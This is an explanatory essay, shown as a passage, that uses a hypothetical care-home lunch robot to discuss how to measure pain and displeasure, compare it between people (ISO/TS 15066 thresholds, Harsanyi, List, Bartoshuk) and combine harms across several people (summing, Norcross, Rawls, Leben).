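Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, considers whether doctors should prolong pain to give patients a better memory of it, and argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. A robot can partly settle the question by counting remembering as an experience too. If the quieter ending spares Cleo a week of dreading lunch, the longer noise may be better for her overall. If she has forgotten the horn by the afternoon, the extra noise only adds displeasure.

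These experiments used short episodes in which people had nothing to do but endure or watch, so the peak-end rule may not work as well for a month of back pain. But they do show that a robot can't treat felt displeasure, remembered displeasure and choice as the same quantity.

### Words, faces and heartbeats

A robot can avoid some memory errors by asking people how they feel during an experience. Psychologists use beepers to prompt people to record their feelings at intervals during the day, and a robot could do the same by speaking. If the robot has to ask later, it could ask two separate questions, as Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest, one about how long the experience lasted and one about how bad it was on average. If Cleo answers "two hours" and "about 3", the robot can multiply the two numbers, which she doesn't do when she judges the experience from memory.

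But asking might change what she feels. Read and Loewenstein (1999) describe experiments in which people who paid attention to the sensation of pain found it less unpleasant than people who tried to distract themselves. A robot that keeps asking Cleo about her hip may draw her attention to it. However, several of the studies in *Back to Bentham?* found that giving ratings during an episode had little or no effect on how people judged it afterwards.

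The robot could also watch her, as a human observer did with patients in the colonoscopy study. The observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and these patients gave no ratings during the examination. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, so it accounted for about half of the variation in them (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Other patients' own minute-by-minute ratings predicted their later ratings about as well, so much of the error probably came from memory rather than poor observation.

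This is encouraging, but the observer was in the room and knew what the doctor was doing. Software that sees only a face has less information. It also has to learn from labelled examples, and the labels contain the errors in the people's ratings or observers' estimates they come from. Cleo might grimace because the soup is too salty. If she had Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, she might be in pain and show very little.

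Heart rate and skin conductance (which rises when people sweat) are harder to fake than a grimace but harder to interpret. Cleo's heart would beat faster if the horn frightened her, but also if she had just climbed the stairs or seen her grandson arrive. Some heart medicines would keep it slow in all three cases. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin treat facial and bodily signs as supplements to what people report. They accept that the measures don't agree perfectly and propose to rely on what they have in common.

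Even fairly accurate software would raise many false alarms if the robot rarely upset anyone. Suppose the software detects 90% of frightened residents and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones, and the robot frightens the resident in 5% of its encounters. In 1,000 encounters, the software would correctly flag 45 of the 50 frightened residents and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 calm ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be real. That is acceptable if the robot responds to an alarm by asking whether the person is all right, but less so if it abandons the lunch delivery.

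The accuracy required depends on the choice. Ana and Ben contribute 10 points to the horn's total, so the horn stays between squeezing past (16.9) and waiting (90) as long as Cleo's score for it is between 7 and 80. An estimate of 60 that could be wrong by 15 points either way is good enough. A fall is harder to score because the designers may not knock Cleo over to measure her pain. They would have to rely on people who have already fallen, and mostly on what those people remember.

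### How hard may a robot press?

Engineers have made the most progress in measuring pain from physical contact. Collaborative robots work beside people in factories with no fence between them, so they sometimes bump into someone or trap a hand. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that limits how hard a robot may bump into or squeeze a person.

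The limits on pressure came from *Kollaborierende Roboter*, a University of Mainz study by Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014). They tested 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. A machine pushed a small, square metal tip with rounded edges against the skin with steadily increasing force until the volunteer pressed a button to show that the pressure had become painful. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV), which paid for the study, published some of the results in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*.

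| Where and what | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle, force (N) | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Chewing muscle, peak pressure (N/cm²) | 34 | 66 | 182 |
| Index fingertip, force (N) | 35 | 58 | 102 |
| Index fingertip, peak pressure (N/cm²) | 84 | 185 | 341 |

(A force of 15 newtons is about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag of flour.)

Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. A metalworker may press the button later because he feels less or because he is slower to call a feeling pain, and the button press doesn't show which. Another study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found an even wider range, from about 6 N/cm² to about 127 N/cm² at one point on the body.

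ISO/TS 15066 set its pressure limits for trapped body parts at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers already felt pain at the limit. To spare 90% of them pain, the limit for the chewing muscle would have to be 34 N/cm², about half the median threshold.

The limits mark only the first slight pain, so they are less harsh than they seem. The Mainz team recorded 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, and DGUV considers the pain threshold a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the points tested. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the insurers aim to keep the strain on people low and tolerable. Depending on the risk, they set the standard at the start of pain or at the start of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise.

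*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) explains that a robot needs a limit on force as well as one on pressure. The permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit. With hypothetical limits of 100 N/cm² and 150 N, a robot could press with up to 100 N over 1 cm², but only up to 150 N over 10 cm². The force limit is needed partly because the spinal cord adds up signals from many nerve endings and passes them on once the total is high enough, so either a few strong signals or many weak ones can cause pain.

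Most of the original limits were provisional, because the Mainz study covered only clamping with a small tip. Behrens and Pliske report further tests on about 110 volunteers between 2015 and 2019. Besides clamping the volunteers, the team struck them with a padded or metal-tipped pendulum, a little faster each time, until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles in advance. Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscles, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. The Mainz team had measured clamping there, but the later tests couldn't supply a limit for blows.

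The current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, includes most of the specification. In the final draft, ISO (2024) put the contact limits in an annex marked "informative", meaning they are guidance, not requirements. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the published edition also contains limit values. But ISO (2025) excludes healthcare and service robots that the public can reach, and in the draft ISO assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult.

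The lunch robot therefore falls outside the standard, and its designers can't simply use the numbers. DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily transfer to sick people. Cleo may bruise at a pressure that a metalworker would hardly notice. But if Ana's diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet, the robot could injure her there before she feels any pain.

Even if the designers had pain thresholds for Ana and Cleo, they would know only where pain begins. They could use that to set a cut-off, but they couldn't weigh a bruise against a cold lunch without knowing how bad the pain becomes. Contact limits also don't cover the horn, which frightens Cleo without touching her.

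### Residents who can't say

Some residents can't give ratings, for example because they have severe dementia. If the robot recorded a missing rating as 0, sounding the horn would total only 10 points whenever such a resident was in the way. That is less than the total for squeezing past, so the robot would sound its horn at residents who couldn't object.

The man with the toasters can't remember the shock and doesn't avoid it, but his gasp shows that it hurts. For a resident with dementia, reactions at the time may likewise be better evidence than later answers or choices. A carer who knows her well can also judge whether she is behaving differently from usual.

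Such estimates are difficult to check. Researchers can compare the software's estimates with people's own ratings, but good results don't show that it works for people who can't give ratings, whose faces and movements may have changed with their illness. The designers could therefore have the robot use a range instead of a single number. If the horn might score anywhere from 20 to 90 for this resident, its total could be as high as 100, which is worse than waiting. Until it knew more, the robot could wait or call a carer.

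### When ratings steer the robot

The volunteers in the pain studies had little to gain by exaggerating. They could end a test early by pressing the button too soon, but that would only have made the limits stricter. Cleo, however, could benefit from exaggerating if the robot acts on what she tells it.

Suppose the designers have ruled out squeezing past, so the robot chooses between the horn (70) and waiting (90). If Cleo raises her score for the horn from 60 to 85, its total becomes 95 and the robot waits. Ben can then raise his score for waiting from 30 to 40, which brings that total to 100, and the robot sounds its horn again. Eventually everyone gives 0 to the option they prefer and 100 to the other. Only Cleo objects to the horn, so it totals 100, while waiting totals 200. The robot is now only counting votes, and the ratings no longer show how bad anything feels.

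People can distort their ratings without meaning to lie. A resident who notices that a 5 gets no response and an 8 brings a nurse will learn to say 8. Others may understate their pain because they don't want to be a nuisance or are afraid of having to move to a nursing ward. The service robot that negotiates between its users' profiles avoids this problem only by assuming that the users are mostly honest.

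The designers could make exaggeration less rewarding by having the robot ask at random times and average the answers over several weeks, so that no single rating decides what happens to today's lunch. A patient resident could still exaggerate every time. Averaging would also make the robot slow to detect that Cleo's new hearing aid had made the horn much worse.

Checking ratings against facial expressions and heart rates would catch some false claims, but it would also cast doubt on honest ratings from people who suffer quietly. Each resident could instead get a fixed allowance of, say, 300 points a week. If Cleo spends 100 on the horn, she has only 200 left for everything else, so she has a reason to save her points for what she minds most. The robot would learn which things bother her more than others, but not how bad any of them is. A resident who had a terrible week would also run out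 of points before it ended.

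## Can one person's displeasure be compared with another's?

The lunch robot adds up displeasure as if a point of Ana's were as bad as a point of Cleo's. Suppose the designers have ruled out squeezing past, so the robot must choose between sounding its horn, for a total displeasure of 70, and waiting, for a total of 90. Compared with waiting, the horn lowers Ana's and Ben's displeasure by 25 points each and raises Cleo's by 30. But if Ana's and Ben's points are only half as bad as Cleo's, their combined reduction is equivalent to 25 of her points, and the robot should wait. The two actions are equally good if Ana's and Ben's points are 0.6 times as bad as Cleo's, because 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the horn is better at any higher ratio.

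People make an interpersonal comparison when they judge that one person's displeasure is greater than, less than or equal to another's. They do this all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a man who can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. It is hard to say what would make his answer right.

### What choices leave out

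The robot can't work out the exchange rate from what the residents choose. Cleo's choices between gambles show how bad the horn is for her compared with her own best and worst outcomes, but she would make the same choices if we doubled all her scores. Waiting would then score 60 for her and the horn 120, so waiting would total 120 and the horn 130, and the robot would wait. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the same point, that people's choices don't settle how strong their preferences are compared with other people's.

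In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that if it was more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, nobody could ever discover the difference. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes the passage.

Choices that involve other people don't help either. If Ana says she would rather eat cold food than have Cleo frightened, we learn how much Ana cares about Cleo, but not how bad the fright would be for Cleo.

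Money is an imperfect common unit because the same sum can matter more to one person than to another. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay £1 to have lunch sooner, and Cleo would pay £1.50 to avoid the horn. The totals favour sounding the horn, by £2 to £1.50, but if Cleo is much poorer than the others, her £1.50 may be the greater sacrifice. Economists can correct for this by weighting each person's money by how much difference income makes to her well-being. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, points out that every method of estimating this difference requires strong assumptions, and concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement. The designers would therefore still have to judge how much money matters to Cleo compared with Ana.

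### Robbins, Harsanyi and List

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons have no scientific basis. Neither Ana nor Cleo can look into the other's mind and measure the displeasure there. List describes this as the orthodox view in economics. In a comment on a fellow economist's paper, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), Robbins called the practical implications of their disagreement very slender. But the lunch robot's decision to sound its horn depends on the exchange rate between one person's displeasure and another's.

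Harsanyi replies that we make comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place. If everyone had the same tastes, Ana could find out how bad the horn is for Cleo by asking how bad it would be for herself. Because tastes differ, she has to imagine having Cleo's characteristics as well as being in her position. Harsanyi writes this as

Cleo's utility = V(Cleo's position, Cleo's characteristics)

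where V stands for the psychological laws that turn a person's circumstances, upbringing and experience into satisfaction. These laws are the same for everyone. So a 30-year-old designer who likes loud music shouldn't ask how she would feel if the horn sounded behind her. She should ask how she would feel if she were Cleo's age, wore a hearing aid and was afraid of falling.

Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will sometimes be badly wrong, especially about people whose background is unlike ours, but a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He thinks the serious difficulties arise in unusual cases, such as telling whether admirers of very obscure abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. He considers ordinary troubles, such as loud noises and cold food, much easier to compare.

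This is a good description of what people do, but it doesn't answer Jevons's objection. To discover V, psychologists would have to check its predictions against comparable measurements of different people's feelings, which they don't have. A version of V in which people with hearing aids feel everything twice as strongly would fit people's choices equally well.

List accepts that the evidence can't settle the matter, but he denies that this makes comparison impossible. He compares the problem to an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary it could also mean "undetached rabbit part". No observation rules out the second translation, yet translators manage well with the first.

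We can treat displeasure in the same way, as part of a theory that explains what we observe. The theory requires us to assume that the same feeling produces the same outward signs in everyone, which no observation can prove. If Ana and Cleo react identically in their words, faces and heartbeats, we give them the same score rather than supposing that Cleo secretly feels a thousand times more.

List describes three attitudes to this assumption. Some people think it is true, perhaps because they think feelings correspond to physical states of the body. Others, including Harsanyi, accept it as good scientific method because it avoids inventing differences that nobody can observe. Sceptics reply that there is no scientific reason to assume anything. Even someone who accepts the assumption should drop it where there is evidence against it, as with residents whose illness or medicine masks their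 reactions. The designers would need a separate correction for each such resident.

List also suggests a way to compare people without reading their feelings from outward signs. The designers could pick two situations and decide, as a moral matter, that each counts the same for everyone. A calm day with lunch on time could score 0 for each resident, and a day without food could score 100. The designers would then use each resident's choices between gambles to place everything else on the scale. Fixing the two scores is a decision to give the residents' basic needs equal importance, and designers can defend it openly on those grounds, though it doesn't reveal how anyone feels. List allows the reference situations to differ from person to person, which would help with Ana, whose diabetes makes a day without food dangerous.

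### Stretching everyone's scale to the same length

The zero-one rule is a simpler version of this idea. It rescales each person's displeasure so that her best outcome scores 0 and her worst scores 1.

If the only options are waiting and sounding the horn, Ana and Ben each score waiting at 1 and the horn at 0, while Cleo scores them the other way round. Waiting totals 2 and the horn totals 1, so the robot sounds its horn. But it would do the same if the horn terrified Cleo and the others barely minded waiting, because with two options the rule only counts how many people prefer each one.

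With more than two options, the result can depend on one that nobody wants. Suppose the robot could also take the food back to the kitchen. On the designers' original scale, this would score 90 for Ana and Ben and 50 for Cleo, who had a late breakfast. All three would rather wait, but adding this option changes their scores for the other two options.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
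| Wait | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Sound the horn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Return to the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

The robot now waits because going hungry has become the worst outcome for Ana and Ben, which makes a late lunch a smaller fraction of their scales. The horn is still Cleo's worst outcome.

The designers could avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale at the best and worst things that could happen to each resident. But suppose Ana and Ben are so placid that the worst thing that could happen to either would feel only half as bad as the worst thing that could happen to Cleo. The rule would treat these worst outcomes as equally bad, and the robot would use an exchange rate of 1 when the true rate was 0.5.

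The philosopher Daniel Hausman used the rule's unfairness in an argument about well-being. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which he published in 1995, he attacked the view that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whatever they feel about it. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to the paper, sets out his argument in three steps:

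1. The only way to compare the preferences of different people is the zero-one rule.
2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. An account of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

If all three are true, well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences. This would be a serious problem for a robot that measured harm by how much its actions frustrated people's preferences, but the lunch robot's designers are trying to measure a feeling instead.

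Weintraub thinks Hausman fails to establish the first step. She adds that the third step, if correct, would also count against other plausible accounts of what is good for people. The designers should take that seriously, because they haven't yet found an acceptable way to compare displeasure either.

### Counting noticeable steps

Francis Edgeworth, who imagined the machine that plots a person's pleasure, also proposed the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as a unit for comparing people's pleasure. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends a version of this unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive.

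*Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) shows how to find such units from choices alone. People don't notice very small differences between their options, such as one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, although textbook economics assumes they do. The number of grains it takes before someone prefers one cup to another shows the size of her step.

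Suppose a step is 5 points for Ana and Ben but 2 points for Cleo, who notices smaller changes. For Ana and Ben, waiting is 25 points worse than the horn, which is 5 steps each and 10 in all. For Cleo, the horn is 30 points worse than waiting, which is 15 steps, so the robot waits. If we double all Cleo's scores, her step also doubles, to 4 points, and the horn is still 15 steps worse for her. The method therefore avoids the problem with using ordinary choices.

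An earlier version of the work, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), states the result as a theorem. If society's preferences meet a weak condition, they must follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and each person's weight is 1 divided by the size of her step. In the example, the weights are 1/5 for Ana and Ben and 1/2 for Cleo, which gives an exchange rate of 0.4.

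The mathematics doesn't show that one step feels as bad to Ana as to Cleo. The method would give more weight to a piano tuner who can hear tiny differences in loudness, even if the horn frightened the tuner no more than other people. It would give less weight to a resident whose dementia kept her from noticing small changes, even if she found a loud noise terrifying. Ng's version avoids the piano tuner problem because it counts steps in the feeling, not in the sound. But then the robot can't find the steps by changing the volume and has to rely on residents' reports of their feelings.

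### Matching one sense against another

Psychologists have the same problem with taste and pain. Linda Bartoshuk discovered supertasters. Her paper *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals* (2000) explains that these people experience tastes much more intensely than others do. On an ordinary scale, each person rates sweetness against the sweetest thing she knows. Everything tastes stronger to a supertaster, so the top of her scale is higher too, and the ratings can hide the difference between her and other people.

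Words such as "very strong" do not provide a fixed scale either. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2004), in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, note that the relative distances between such labels stay about the same, but the intensities they stand for depend on what people are rating. A very strong smell of soup may be much weaker than a very strong pain.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* describes one solution, magnitude matching, in which people compare the sensation with one from an unrelated sense. For example, they could adjust a sound until its loudness seems to match the sweetness of a drink. If supertasters choose louder sounds than other people do, and the two groups hear equally well, the drink must taste sweeter to the supertasters.

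The lunch robot could ask residents to adjust a lamp until its light seems as intense as their displeasure. Suppose Ana and Ben match a score of 50 to the brightness of a reading lamp, while Cleo matches it to the brightness of a car's headlights. If they all see brightness alike, Cleo's points stand for more displeasure than theirs. But if Cleo has cataracts, she may need the headlights to see as much light as the others do, and the robot would overestimate her displeasure.

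This problem is less serious when researchers compare large groups. Good and bad eyesight should be about equally common among supertasters and other people, so the differences roughly cancel out, but they don't among three residents. Sočan similarly notes in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that a psychological test can be good enough to compare the averages of two groups, yet two people with the same score, one from each group, may still differ in what the test is meant to measure.

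Another method asks people to rate an experience against the strongest liking or disliking of any kind that they can imagine. *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point*, a study of how people rate food, explains that this allows valid comparisons between groups only if their most extreme experiences are unrelated to food. In a care home, the most extreme experience a resident can imagine would often be related to the one being rated. If the worst thing Cleo can imagine is another broken hip, and the horn frightens her because it might make her fall, her fear of falling affects both how much she dislikes the horn and the extreme she rates it against.

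Bartoshuk herself thought it unlikely that anyone would find a perfect standard, according to a letter in Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports*.

### How differently people use rating scales

Some of the difference between two people's ratings comes from how they use numbers, which researchers can measure. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online respondents to rate their happiness, anxiety and other aspects of their lives on a slider from 0 to 100. They also answered 18 calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. In some, respondents judged a picture, such as how dark a circle was, and in others they rated the well-being of an imaginary person.

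People differed a great deal in how they used the scale. Those who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give high numbers about their own lives, and those who used only the middle of the slider for one set of questions tended to do so for the other. Apart from random error, two numbers described each respondent's habits well. One measured how far her answers shifted up or down compared with the average respondent's, and the other measured how spread out they were. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use affected ratings of all kinds.

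Suppose the average person rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80 for darkness, and Cleo rates them at 35, 50 and 65. She uses half as much of the scale as the average person. If she rates displeasure in the same way, her 30 for waiting corresponds to an average person's 10, and her 60 for the horn corresponds to 70. If Ana and Ben are average, the total displeasure is now 70 for waiting and 80 for the horn, so the robot waits instead of sounding the horn.

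The variance in well-being between people fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues had allowed for random errors and for differences in how people used the scale. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction was related to characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several of the results for anxiety.

A robot would have trouble using this method for individual residents. Benjamin and colleagues warn that with only a few calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are biased and noisy, so they estimate averages and other statistics for groups instead. The robot couldn't rely on the average correction for women of Cleo's age either, because people within a demographic group differed greatly in how they used the scale. It could ask Cleo many more questions over several weeks, but her use of the scale might change during that time. How widely people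 spread their answers was nearly 90% stable after about seven weeks, but how far they shifted them was only about 50% stable.

Even a perfect correction would adjust only for how Cleo reports her feelings. If she and Ana rate the circles identically, they probably use numbers in the same way. But the horn may frighten one of them far more than the other even if they give it the same high rating, because rating circles doesn't measure how intensely a person feels fear. The questions about imaginary people come closer to measuring feelings, but respondents may differ in how much they sympathise with the person or in the details they fill in.

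The steps on a person's own scale may also be uneven. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) finds mild unevenness in experiments and examines how much it matters for more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Allowing for unevenness almost never changed whether something raised or lowered well-being, but the relative sizes of different effects were unreliable. This is a problem for the lunch robot because everybody agrees that the horn is bad for Cleo and good for Ana and Ben, and the robot's choice depends entirely on the relative sizes of those effects.

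### Which comparisons does the robot need?

The designers may need only some kinds of comparison. Harsanyi distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether Cleo is worse off than Ana, from comparisons of differences, such as whether the horn causes Cleo more displeasure than it spares Ana. List adds a third kind, which places each person above or below a fixed point that means the same for everyone.

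| Method | What must be comparable | Question for the lunch robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with or without penalty weights | Units | Is 25 points as big a difference for Ana as for Cleo? |
| Worst-off rule | Levels | Is Cleo at 60 worse off than Ana at 30? |
| Shared cut-off | Each person's level against one point | Is this worse for Cleo than the agreed limit? |

Adding up scores doesn't require people's levels of displeasure to be comparable. Suppose the designers discover that all of Ana's and Ben's scores are 40 points too low, perhaps because both are in constant pain that the robot has missed. Ana and Ben are now each at 70 if the robot waits and 45 if it sounds the horn. The totals rise to 170 for waiting and 150 for the horn, but the horn is still better by 20 points. Under the worst-off rule, however, the correction changes the better option from waiting to the horn, because the highest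 score for waiting rises from 30 to 70 while the highest for the horn stays at 60.

Of the three, the shared cut-off requires the least comparison between people. If the limit is pain that needs a doctor, a nurse can judge whether Cleo has reached it without considering Ana. The designers still have to decide that this limit is right for both residents. Priority levels can require even less comparison at the highest level. If the first concern is the chance of injury, the robot can compare actions on that concern without scoring anyone's displeasure, but it needs comparable units once it moves on to total displeasure.

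Harsanyi also shows that anyone who has a cardinal scale for each person and accepts comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of differences. Suppose we know that Ana and Cleo are equally well off on a calm day and equally badly off with a broken hip. The distance between those two points must then be the same for both, so we can convert one person's scale to the other's, just as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit once we know the freezing and boiling points of water on each scale. Designers who can only rank people's levels could still use the worst-off rule, but they couldn't sum displeasure across people.

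### Ranking only when every plausible rate agrees

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that economists had considered only two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Under partial comparability, the designers choose a range of plausible exchange rates between one person's displeasure and another's, instead of a single rate. The robot ranks one action above another only if it is better at every rate in the range.

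Suppose the designers are confident only that one of Ana's or Ben's points is worth between half and twice as much as one of Cleo's. The table gives the expected totals in Cleo's points and again includes the option of squeezing past.

| Value of Ana's and Ben's points | Wait | Sound the horn | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 65 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 80 | 26.9 |

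Squeezing past ranks first at every rate, and would even if Jevons's thousandfold differences were possible, because no other action has a lower expected displeasure for any of the three people. Its expected displeasure is 5 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 6.9 for Cleo. Doubts about comparing people's displeasure therefore give the robot no reason to avoid the risk of Cleo falling.

Once the designers have excluded squeezing past by some other means, the robot can't rank waiting against the horn, because waiting is better at a rate of 0.5 and the horn is better at 1 and 2. That doesn't make the two equally good, so the robot shouldn't flip a coin. It could call a carer or follow a default that the home has chosen, such as waiting.

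The range itself is a matter of judgement. If the designers make it too wide, the robot will rank one action above another only when nobody does worse under it. If they make it too narrow, they are back to pretending that they know the exchange rate. Evidence about how residents use rating scales can help them to narrow it, and they don't need to find the exact rate. They only need to know whether it is above 0.6. (If Ana and Ben have different rates, the two must add up to more than 1.2.)

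Sometimes the robot can choose without knowing which rate is right. If a third hungry resident with the same scores as Ana and Ben were waiting for lunch, the horn would save 75 points instead of 50, and the two actions would balance at a rate of 0.4. Every rate from 0.5 to 2 would then favour sounding the horn.

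## How should harms to several people be combined into one ranking?

Even if the designers have settled on an exchange rate that makes a point of displeasure equally bad whoever has it, they still have to decide how to combine the points. So far the lunch robot has mostly added them up. But one resident at 100 points and twenty residents at 5 points each give the same total, and many people wouldn't call those outcomes equally bad.

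The corridor is a fairly mild test of this. In a harder case, Cleo has a broken hip and no carer is free. The robot can fetch her painkillers first or serve supper to the other 40 residents first.

| Action | Cleo | Each of the other 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers first | 10 | 30 | 1,210 |
| Supper first | 100 | 5 | 300 |

### Adding up the harms

A robot that minimizes the sum would serve supper while Cleo lies in pain. Fetching the painkillers first spares her 90 points of harm and adds 25 for each of the others, so four late suppers are enough to outweigh the pain in her hip. A longer scale would only raise the number of late suppers needed. If Cleo's evening without painkillers scored 1,000, 40 late suppers would outweigh it, and the home has 40 other residents.

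Philosophers usually discuss this problem by comparing many mild headaches with one death. If we can add up harms, some number of mild headaches must be worse than one person's death, and someone who judges actions only by their results would have to allow killing an innocent person to cure that many headaches. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts this conclusion and argues that enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through more serious injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are therefore worse than one death.

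One way to avoid this conclusion is to reject a step in the argument. But someone who thinks that no number of mutilations could outweigh a death has to say that one death would be worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe. The other way is to reject transitivity. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people a headache. If each of these outcomes is worse than one of the others and better than the third, the driver has no best option.

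A sequence of harms can also get steadily worse without ever reaching death, just as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches 1. So Norcross needs a chain with a finite number of steps. His has a handful, and his opponents have to say which step is wrong. *Headaches, Lives and Value* (Dorsey, 2009) takes this approach, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life.

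Norcross also thinks that most of us already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year and would mainly inconvenience people, yet few think the country is obliged to introduce one. He considers several possible differences between this case and the headaches. Drivers' acceptance of the risk doesn't separate the two cases, because children in the back seat and people who die from the extra air pollution haven't accepted it. Killing someone may be worse than letting her die, but this would block the argument only if it were so much worse that we should let everyone in the universe die rather than kill one person.

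The comparison with speed limits fits squeezing past Cleo in the corridor better than it fits serving supper before helping the woman with the broken hip. Squeezing past Cleo, like driving fast, spreads a small risk over many occasions for the sake of convenience. Serving supper first leaves one particular woman in severe pain, and accepting the small risk doesn't clearly commit anyone to accepting that.

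In a later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that ordinary judgements about these cases form a circle. Most people think one death is worse than five million headaches. They also think one death is less bad than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death from poisonous gas. But they think it is acceptable for each of those people to take the same risk by driving to buy headache pills, which suggests that the risk is better than the headaches. Beckers and colleagues reply that there is no circle, because people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the risk from the gas. That may explain the judgements, but the robot's designers still have to choose one way to count a one-in-a-million risk.

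### The worst-off rule

The worst-off rule gives the opposite answer about the hip. The robot compares the worst-affected person under each action, whose score is 30 if it fetches the painkillers and 100 if it serves supper. It therefore fetches the painkillers, and would do so even if 40,000 people were waiting for supper. It would also fetch them if they barely worked and lowered Cleo's score only from 100 to 99, which is hard to defend.

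The rule's best-known supporter is the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles for a society are those we would choose if we didn't know who we would be in it. He thought that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would make the worst-off position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs.

Derek Leben applied the idea to self-driving cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action and works out which action a self-interested person would agree to from behind a veil of ignorance. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives an example in which four pedestrians step into the road and the car can brake or swerve into a wall.

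| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. The algorithm picks the action with the higher figure, so the car brakes and probably kills all four pedestrians. If the two figures were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected number of deaths would hardly change. When the lowest chances are tied, the algorithm sets them aside and compares the next lowest. If everything is tied, it chooses at random.

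In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's answer. The most obvious objection to it is the number of deaths Leben's rule can allow. Leben replies that people who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian might prefer his rule, and that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently.

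The first reply is doubtful. If you had an equal chance of being any of the five people, your chance of survival would be about 24% if the car braked and 79% if it swerved, so a self-interested person would want it to swerve. Rawls avoided this kind of calculation by assuming that people behind the veil don't know the probabilities. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson 2018) says that much of the debate about Rawls's argument is over whether he could justify that assumption. The assumption is especially hard to justify here because the algorithm itself uses probabilities.

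Leben also discusses the worry that his rule rewards vulnerability. The passenger survives because the wall is slightly more dangerous to him than the car is to the pedestrians, so people might have a reason to go without protection. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, this incentive is weak because such dilemmas are rare and protection helps in every other accident.

### Worst result or worst prospect?

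For the lunch robot in the corridor, the worst-off rule gives different answers depending on whether the designers apply it to the worst result that anyone might suffer or to each person's expected displeasure.

| Action | Worst possible result for anyone | Highest expected displeasure for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 30 |
| Sound the horn | 60 | 60 |
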